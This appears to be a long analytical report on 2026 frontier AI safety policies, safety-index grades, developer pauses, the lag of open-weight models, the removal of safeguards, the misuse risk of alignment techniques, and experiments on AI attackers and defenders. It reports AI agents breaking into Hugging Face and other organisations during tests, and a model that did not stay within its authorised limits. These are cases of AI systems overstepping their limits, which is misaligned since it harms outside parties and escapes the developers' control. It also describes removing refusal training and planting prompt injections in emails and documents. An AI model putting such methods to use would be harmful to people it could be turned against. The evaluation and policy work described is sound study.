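*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists twelve developers that have published such a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve are among the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments connected with the 2024 Seoul summit, which included a promise to publish one. The eight signatories not on Zhu's list include IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral, and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the commitments.

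The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has somewhat different supporters. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer had signed. The code requires the makers of the most advanced models to keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A developer missing from Zhu's list may therefore have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

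The Chinese record is a little better than it first appears. In December 2024, a group of companies that included DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report published that November. Where the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. The report does not commit these companies to anything, but it makes ignorance an unlikely reason for Chinese developers' failure to publish their own thresholds.

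A published policy is useful only as long as the developer keeps to it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve policy revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The new version of its policy drops the figure and refers only to "historical rates", which makes it easier to argue that a model has not crossed the threshold.

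Developers also made 173 additions, so gains and losses were about equal in number. This count doesn't show whether the policies became weaker overall, because one promise to stop training may matter more than ten promises to hold meetings. The count also depends on judgement. Language models did much of the coding and all of the checks on it, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When other models coded a sample, their totals differed somewhat but showed the same pattern.

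Readers who relied on the developers' own summaries would have missed much of this. When developers published accounts of their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the significant changes and did not mention 30 per cent at all. They left 70 per cent of weakenings unclear, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Companies whose own caution depends on what their rivals do may therefore find out late, or never, that a rival has relaxed its rules.

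### How outsiders grade the developers

The most recent independent grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the graders used public data and information the companies chose to provide. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), used the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

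Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and 2.66 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a C for both OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed. xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) failed, and Mistral came last. No company earned an A in any subject, and the reviewers judged all nine companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

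The grades measure how a company manages risk and how open it is about doing so. They do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek points out. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may be due more to missing answers than to negligence. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method does not suit its approach of releasing its models openly. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and another group of reviewers might have been more lenient.

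The ranking gives some reason for optimism. The three companies with the best grades also make many of the most capable models, so relatively careful developers control most of the strongest systems. But those three got Cs, and three of the nine companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies, to counter the pressure for profit. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, after publishing a new safety policy in April that accounts for 57 of the 173 additions in Zhu's count. xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period. Since one company rose and the other fell, these two cases are not much evidence that reputational pressure works.

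### Promises under pressure in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, promised to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that made this promise conditional. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in this revision: 56 losses, 4 improvements and 26 additions.

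In the race model with public information, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and Anthropic has written much the same rule into its new policy. A reasonable argument for the rule is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones may reach the most dangerous capabilities first, with nobody ahead of them to build defences. But every developer can use this argument, and when several of them are nearly level, it gives none of them a reason to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

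Yet within months two of these companies did pause. OpenAI discovered in July that during a test its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

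OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after the large training run resumed. Later that month, after further incidents, it announced that it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

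These events fit Shah's prediction quite well. The systems failed before they could do catastrophic damage, and their developers stopped work to correct them. The events also count against a literal reading of the race model, because OpenAI stopped even though strong rivals were close behind it. One explanation is that the break-ins had harmed other companies and attracted investigators, so carrying on would have hurt OpenAI itself. Krueger's argument would then still apply to dangers whose harm falls almost entirely on other people.

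Shah had also expected developers to repair the fault before redeploying, but their record on this is worse. The safeguards OpenAI added in August did not prevent the September incidents. All the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. Competitors did not wait. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

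Amodei had tried to address the competition directly in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

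The replies look like those of conditional cooperators. Admitting evaluators takes a company little time, so Anthropic could offer to do it alone and OpenAI could match the offer within days. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, and none volunteered to go first.

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

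The auditors could still help if they reported openly, because AI companies could then see which rivals were taking precautions, as players could in the public-goods experiments. The accord also includes xAI, which signed less than three months after failing the safety index. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, and no Chinese or European developer has signed it.

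### Legal duties and their limits

Laws can give companies a reason to adopt safety measures that they would not adopt voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which did not sign the code of practice, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did, because the code is only one way of showing compliance.

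California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of changing it significantly, a justification for the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

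The California law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, but they can be fined up to $1 million each time they break their own rules. This gives them a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make weaker ones. Zhu's data show no sign so far that the law has encouraged weaker commitments. In the three revisions before the law took effect, 78 per cent of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72 per cent in the five revisions after it. With so few revisions, however, the data could easily miss a moderate effect. The fine is also small for the companies concerned. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

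All these laws apply to developers above a certain size or to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They do much less to constrain small groups that modify models others have released, and in practice they do not constrain extortionists, who are already breaking the law. The EU can in principle fine a foreign developer that offers its model in Europe, but it would struggle to collect from one with no business there.

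Rules elsewhere are often less extensive. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying that developers comply. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents, or for governing the supply of data and open-source AI.

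Governments have also exempted much of their own activity. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the World Internet Conference left military AI out of its assessment. These rules would therefore not cover the aggressive states that Bengio worries about, even if every company obeyed them.

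## How far capable models spread, and what alignment does for a bad user

A company that runs a model on its own computers can notice an extortionist's requests and close the account. It can do neither if it has published the model's weights and the extortionist runs a separate copy. The critics' objection therefore depends a good deal on how capable the publicly downloadable models are.

### How far open models trail closed ones

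Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It compared models using a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model then available and measured the time since the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

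This method makes open models' lag look shorter. It counts a statistical tie as catching up. If Epoch instead requires the open model to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The method also measures the lag from the date the matched closed model loses its lead rather than from its release. If a closed model comes out on 1 January and leads until 1 April, and an open model matches it on 1 July, Epoch counts three months, although the capability has existed for six. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

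Epoch gives two more reasons to think the true gap is larger. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains an example of the second. On a public test of graduate-level science, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 42 and 78. The gap may have been smaller on the science test partly because that test is too easy to separate good models, but overall CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released six months earlier.

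For the extortionist, skill at breaking into computers matters more than a general score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that skill in GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and a few that would normally need ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

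The higher figure comes from a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and the networks have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underrate them.

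AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed. Epoch's general measure of the lag rose slightly, from three months in its previous analysis to four. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were released before April 2026. That month, two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing.

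Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was still well short of that new standard. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did complete the whole attack by itself in one of ten attempts. In a test with 41 flaws in browser software, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, which the best models achieved 20 times on average. By October, a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Estimates of the lag differ by a few months, but none suggests that a capability stays exclusive to closed models for years.

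### Falling prices and a small group of developers

Open models also make the same capability cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than the closed model it matched, so the price drop varies. These are advertised prices, and tasks that a model solves every time are probably the easier ones. Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier to access. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

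Far fewer organisations can build such models than can use them. In Epoch's table from May 2026, at least six developers had a model that scored 150 or more, the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. They included four American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta) and two Chinese ones (Moonshot and Alibaba). Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, fell short by less than a tenth of a point. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, but most Chinese developers publish their best models. Others can then modify these models, and Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese originals.

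This concentration supports the optimists somewhat, because a handful of companies decide how capable the world's open models are, and some of them have become more careful. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had kept back the weights of its latest Qwen model. The Chinese government had just proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If these changes last, the lag on the most dangerous abilities could lengthen, but the changes don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

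### Theft and copying

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without any lag. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that leading models already cost around $100 million to train, which makes them worth stealing, and that even the CIA, the National Security Agency and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model for another purpose, just as the original developer could. These advantages explain why someone would steal a model, but don't show how often it happens. A thief would also need enough computing power to run a large model, which a government has but a lone extortionist usually lacks.

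*Distillation* is a slower way of copying, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. A Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models and smuggling in American chips. According to Trivium China Podcast, China replies that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on the hardest cyber tasks. This is plausible because a copy can learn only from answers the original gives, and American companies block many requests for help with such tasks. If so, distillation keeps followers close behind the leaders without helping them overtake, and how far behind they stay depends partly on how well the leaders protect themselves.

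### What a head start is worth

LeCun predicted that the bad guys would always trail, and the measurements support this for downloadable models. When two sides compete directly and the better AI wins, a permanent lead of some months may be all that good actors need. A bank will stop most fraudsters if its fraud detection is always half a year ahead of their tools.

Some capabilities, however, are dangerous even when others have better models, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Suppose a closed model gains this ability in January and its developer successfully blocks such requests. If open models lag by six months, anyone can download an equivalent in July. The number of people with the means then rises from a few developers' staff to everyone with suitable hardware, and this number made nearly all the difference to the risk in the earlier calculation. The majority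 still has a six-month lead over the newest open model, but that lead no longer prevents the harm.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and small differences in its length can matter a great deal. If 1,000 hospitals need to repair a flaw, and half of those still vulnerable install the repair each month, about 62 remain exposed after four months and about eight after seven. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch's page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

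Defenders would need a longer head start in biology than in software. Improving the air in public buildings would probably take years, so a six-month head start would cover only the beginning of the work.

Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has many skilled engineers and most hospitals have few.

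The lead also limits how long careful companies can pause to test their models. Qian quotes Amodei's warning, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Karnofsky's imaginary company Magma had six months to two years before a rival could match it. Present leads over open models are at or below the bottom of that range, and leads among the American companies are even smaller. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

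### Whether safeguards travel with a model

Most safeguards are part of the service through which people use a model, so a downloaded copy lacks them. The copy can keep its trained tendency to refuse requests, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which very small amounts of further training overwrote refusal training, which they call a "shallow behavioral gloss".

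Official evaluations have found large differences in how often models refuse. According to the Just Security article, a DeepSeek model tested by CAISI complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers tried publicly known ways around refusals. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit real flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber work that the British and American testers gave it.

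The comparison is somewhat unequal because CAISI tested the American models with the filters their companies add for the public, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may add to their services. This is unfair as a judgement of the companies' products, but it is the right comparison for someone choosing a tool for a crime, who can also run the Chinese models without filters. CAISI regards its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people can get by asking. A determined bad actor would also tamper with GLM-5.2, and the test shows only how the model behaves before that.

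A careful developer's work protects the public only while the developer controls the model's weights. If the weights are published, an extortionist can remove the model's refusals while keeping its skill and obedience.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data for several language models. The models performed normally on other subjects. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards for open models could. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after someone downloads the model.

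The method has clear limits. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of what the developer left out. The models could also still use dangerous information included in a request, so a person who already had the right documents could get help understanding them. An AI agent that can search the internet might find those documents itself.

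The method suits some dangers better than others. A general assistant can do without details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, since few of its users have a legitimate need for them. Finding flaws in software is different, because a hospital needs that skill as much as an extortionist does. Tencent and Moonshot faced this problem when they reduced their models' offensive abilities. Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models have improved at defence while losing offensive skill, but it is not yet clear whether anyone can separate the two cleanly.

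Filtering also has to happen before or during training, so nobody can apply it to a model already in circulation. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) notes that substantially changing the original data means retraining from scratch, which only well-resourced developers can do. Filtering therefore depends entirely on whether those developers want to do it.

### How alignment can help a bad user

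Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI trained it in two stages in 2022 and 2023. The first made it as helpful as possible, and the second taught it to avoid harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a tester's experience with the version between the stages. That version was intent-aligned with its user, had almost no safeguards, and did its best to satisfy every request, however vicious. When the tester posed as a radical opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. OpenAI had no plans to release this version.

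Guest and his co-authors call the general difficulty the *bad principal problem*, where the principal is whoever the AI serves. Better alignment with a decent developer makes a system refuse more of the requests the developer disapproves of, but if the principal is a criminal or a violent government, better alignment just makes the system serve them better.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung turn this into an argument about present techniques:

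1. To carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI, a person needs it to follow instructions reliably. With a badly aligned system, a catastrophic misuse would be very hard and perhaps impossible.
2. Alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and responsive, which removes that obstacle.
3. The techniques work whatever aims somebody trains into the system, so people with sufficient access can use them to replace the developer's aims with their own.
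4. Effective techniques therefore make it less likely that an AI will seize power for itself, and more likely that a person will use one to do so.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful, honest and harmless, illustrates the second step. Harmlessness works against misuse, but helpfulness and honesty make a model a better adviser to everybody, including criminals. *Representation engineering* illustrates the third step. Developers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen them. The same procedure can weaken honesty or strengthen a tendency to seek power. Even the corrigibility that Christiano wants has this drawback, because a system that lets its owner correct it will also let a thief give it new goals.

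CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 partly fits the argument. The testers planted hostile instructions in emails and documents to turn the model against its user, and none of the publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded. So GLM-5.2 was quite good at protecting its user, which is what customers pay for, but much less reliable at preventing its user from harming others.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that the tradeoff is inevitable. In principle, an AI could serve everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. They admit that this helps less in practice, since someone with the weights could overwrite those aims. They see more promise in research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, without giving anyone a new way to control it. An AI with limited goals that it can finish might also be less inclined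 to seek power, even if its aims were slightly wrong.

They emphasise measures outside the technology most. Slower races between developers, independent checks before release and clear liability for damage would probably reduce both dangers. Open release, by contrast, may involve a tradeoff, because it gives more people the chance to misuse a model but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few organisations to monopolise AI.

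The argument concerns future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. Its first step is weaker for crimes that need little precision, since somebody who only wants to wreck a hospital's network can put up with a tool that often misbehaves. The argument also doesn't justify stopping alignment research. Companies will make their models obedient anyway because obedience sells, so stopping would mostly eliminate the work that has no commercial value. Guest and his co-authors recommend that governments and charities concentrate on that work, while denying malicious groups large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models.

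In Bengio's formula, with the invented figures used earlier, universal alignment cut the risk of catastrophe from 5.8 to 3 per cent by eliminating careless loss of control. But if obedient AI led more people to attempt a catastrophe, so that the chance of a deliberate attempt rose from 30 to 58 per cent, the risk would return to 5.8 per cent.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments that want to control what people read have already used alignment methods to do so. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods serve any purpose equally well. A developer can train a model to withhold the history of a massacre in the same way as they would train it to withhold bomb-making instructions. To avoid disputes over the limits of free speech, Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense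 of users who have no say.

Most of their evidence comes from China, where rules in force since 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann describe censorship at each stage of a model's development:

- **Training data.** Chinese companies filter out problematic material and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has built a collection of approved texts for training.
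- **Later training.** The regulator reportedly requires companies to test each model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse. About half of the latter concern political ideology and criticism of the party.
- **Use.** Journalists from the Financial Times watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

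Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because xAI had rewritten its standing instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which suggests that xAI could not control the model precisely.

Much of this evidence comes from press reports, and outsiders can rarely see how a company produced a given refusal. Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that a government can censor without any of these methods, for instance by banning foreign models, as China does. In democracies, courts and constitutions offer some protection. But readers may never notice what a model leaves out, as they would notice a ban.

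Censorship that a company adds to its own service, like many safeguards, disappears when somebody runs the model elsewhere. Gaps in the training data remain, which is why filtering that data is attractive as a protection against biological weapons. These gaps can also spread to other developers' models. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available Chinese text had already passed through state censorship.

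Ball and Hackemann propose independent audits, better tests for hidden bias and a variety of competing models, but they do not want alignment research to stop. A variety of competing models is hard to combine with limits on how far capable models spread. A downloadable model that nobody can monitor may help an extortionist attack a hospital, but it may also be the only one that will answer a dissident's questions.

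## Experiments on attackers, defenders and mixed groups of AI agents

A person who downloads a model without safeguards still has to put its answers into practice. Amodei fears that AI could give a loner a trained virologist's abilities, while Xing doubts that advice can replace practical skill. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps attackers and defenders. They have also put a few harmful AI agents into cooperative groups to see whether the others can keep the group working.

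### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists often use. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could search the internet but not use AI.

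The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the AI users (5.2 per cent) and five of the others (6.6 per cent) did. The difference of one person is not statistically significant, but most of the beginners who used AI still did not complete the tasks.

AI seems to have helped the novices get further before they failed. Those who used it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance by about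 a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore weak evidence about a moderate benefit and much better evidence against an enormous one. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who want to start an epidemic, AI raised the number with the necessary skill from ten to 1,000. That hundredfold increase is far above the upper end of the interval, which is 2.62 both for a typical task and for completing all three central tasks.

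Some details of the trial support Xing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions don't. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Between the second week and the last, the AI users came to rate AI's help lower, while the people without AI came to think it would have helped them more.

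However, the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the result may not hold for newer ones. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, while a determined attacker could practise for longer and use software that connects a model to specialised tools. The trial also made some of the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

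The five people who succeeded with only the internet had no AI and hardly any experience, yet they completed the central tasks in eight weeks when given a laboratory. This suggests that a lack of equipment, materials or persistence may stop more people than a lack of knowledge does. If so, Zuckerberg's proposed controls on physical materials could offer substantial protection, whatever open models can explain.

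### Attacks on simulated networks

AI is much closer to carrying out an entire cyberattack than an entire biological attack, because a cyberattack requires no physical work. The best American models already complete most of the 32 steps on the AI Security Institute's *cyber range*, the simulated company network where the institute also tested Kimi K3.

The range has no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice an unusual login, disconnect a computer or change its passwords during the attack. Even a modest ability to detect intruders makes a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step and stop the attack as soon as they notice one. An attacker skilled enough to perform all 32 steps would then finish only about 19 per cent of the time. That figure would be about 72 per cent if the chance of noticing each step were 1 per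 cent, and about 3 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

It makes less difference to an attacker with many possible victims. An extortionist with a 19 per cent chance against each of ten hospitals would have an 88 per cent chance of getting into at least one, unless the first hospital to notice warned the others in time.

Failed attempts also have no consequences on the range. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but on a real network, nine failures might have led to its detection before it succeeded. On the other hand, a human accomplice could help a model past the steps where it gets stuck, and criminals can look for organisations with worse security than the simulated one. The results therefore show what a model might do to an unmonitored network, and many small organisations probably don't monitor theirs. They don't test LeCun's "my good AI against your bad AI", because no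 good AI defends the network.

### Flaws found, repaired and installed

The best public measurements of AI used for defence come from searches for software flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition between seven automated systems. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and the systems had to find and repair them without human help. They found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and produced repairs for 11. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months, and that people had checked each one before it was submitted.

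So AI can already do some of the work that Zuckerberg expects of it. But in the competition, no attacker was trying to find the same flaws first, and nobody had to install the repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also leaves out the time it takes to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else, send it out and install it.

Suppose a hospital's software contains 100 flaws. Defenders find 90 of them, the makers repair 80 per cent of those in time, and the hospital installs 90 per cent of the repairs. This closes about 65 flaws and leaves 35 open. If better AI helped the defenders find all 100, the hospital would close only seven more, because some repairs would still arrive late or not be installed. Installing a repair on nearly every machine may not be enough. If a hospital has 200 computers and each has a 99 per cent chance of having received a particular repair, the chance that all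 of them have it is only 13 per cent. Some hospitals also depend on old equipment whose maker no longer issues repairs, so finding new flaws in it would not lead to repairs they could install.

In 2026, AI companies began giving their strongest cyber models to selected defenders first. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI with the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September. If the makers of common software have such a model before criminals do, they can fix many flaws while those flaws are still hard to find. This also helps organizations that use the software but may never get early access themselves, such as small hospitals.

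Like LeCun's argument, this practice relies on good actors having better tools, but it restricts access to them, whereas LeCun wanted everything released as widely as possible. AI companies also have to decide who counts as a defender, and every additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could misuse the model. The advantage is temporary because open-weight models trail in cyber skill by roughly half a year. Neither company can easily show how many attacks the practice has prevented, because that would require comparing software whose makers got early access with similar software whose makers did not.

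### How a stubborn minority changes a convention

Altman's argument that many good AIs would stop the occasional bad one assumes that the good ones will remain good when they interact with bad ones. Several experiments have tested how easily a few AI agents can change what the rest of a group does.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built groups of 24 agents (48 for one of the models), each made up of copies of a single language model. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter without consulting the other. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see its last few encounters but did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on a single letter, a convention like driving on the left.

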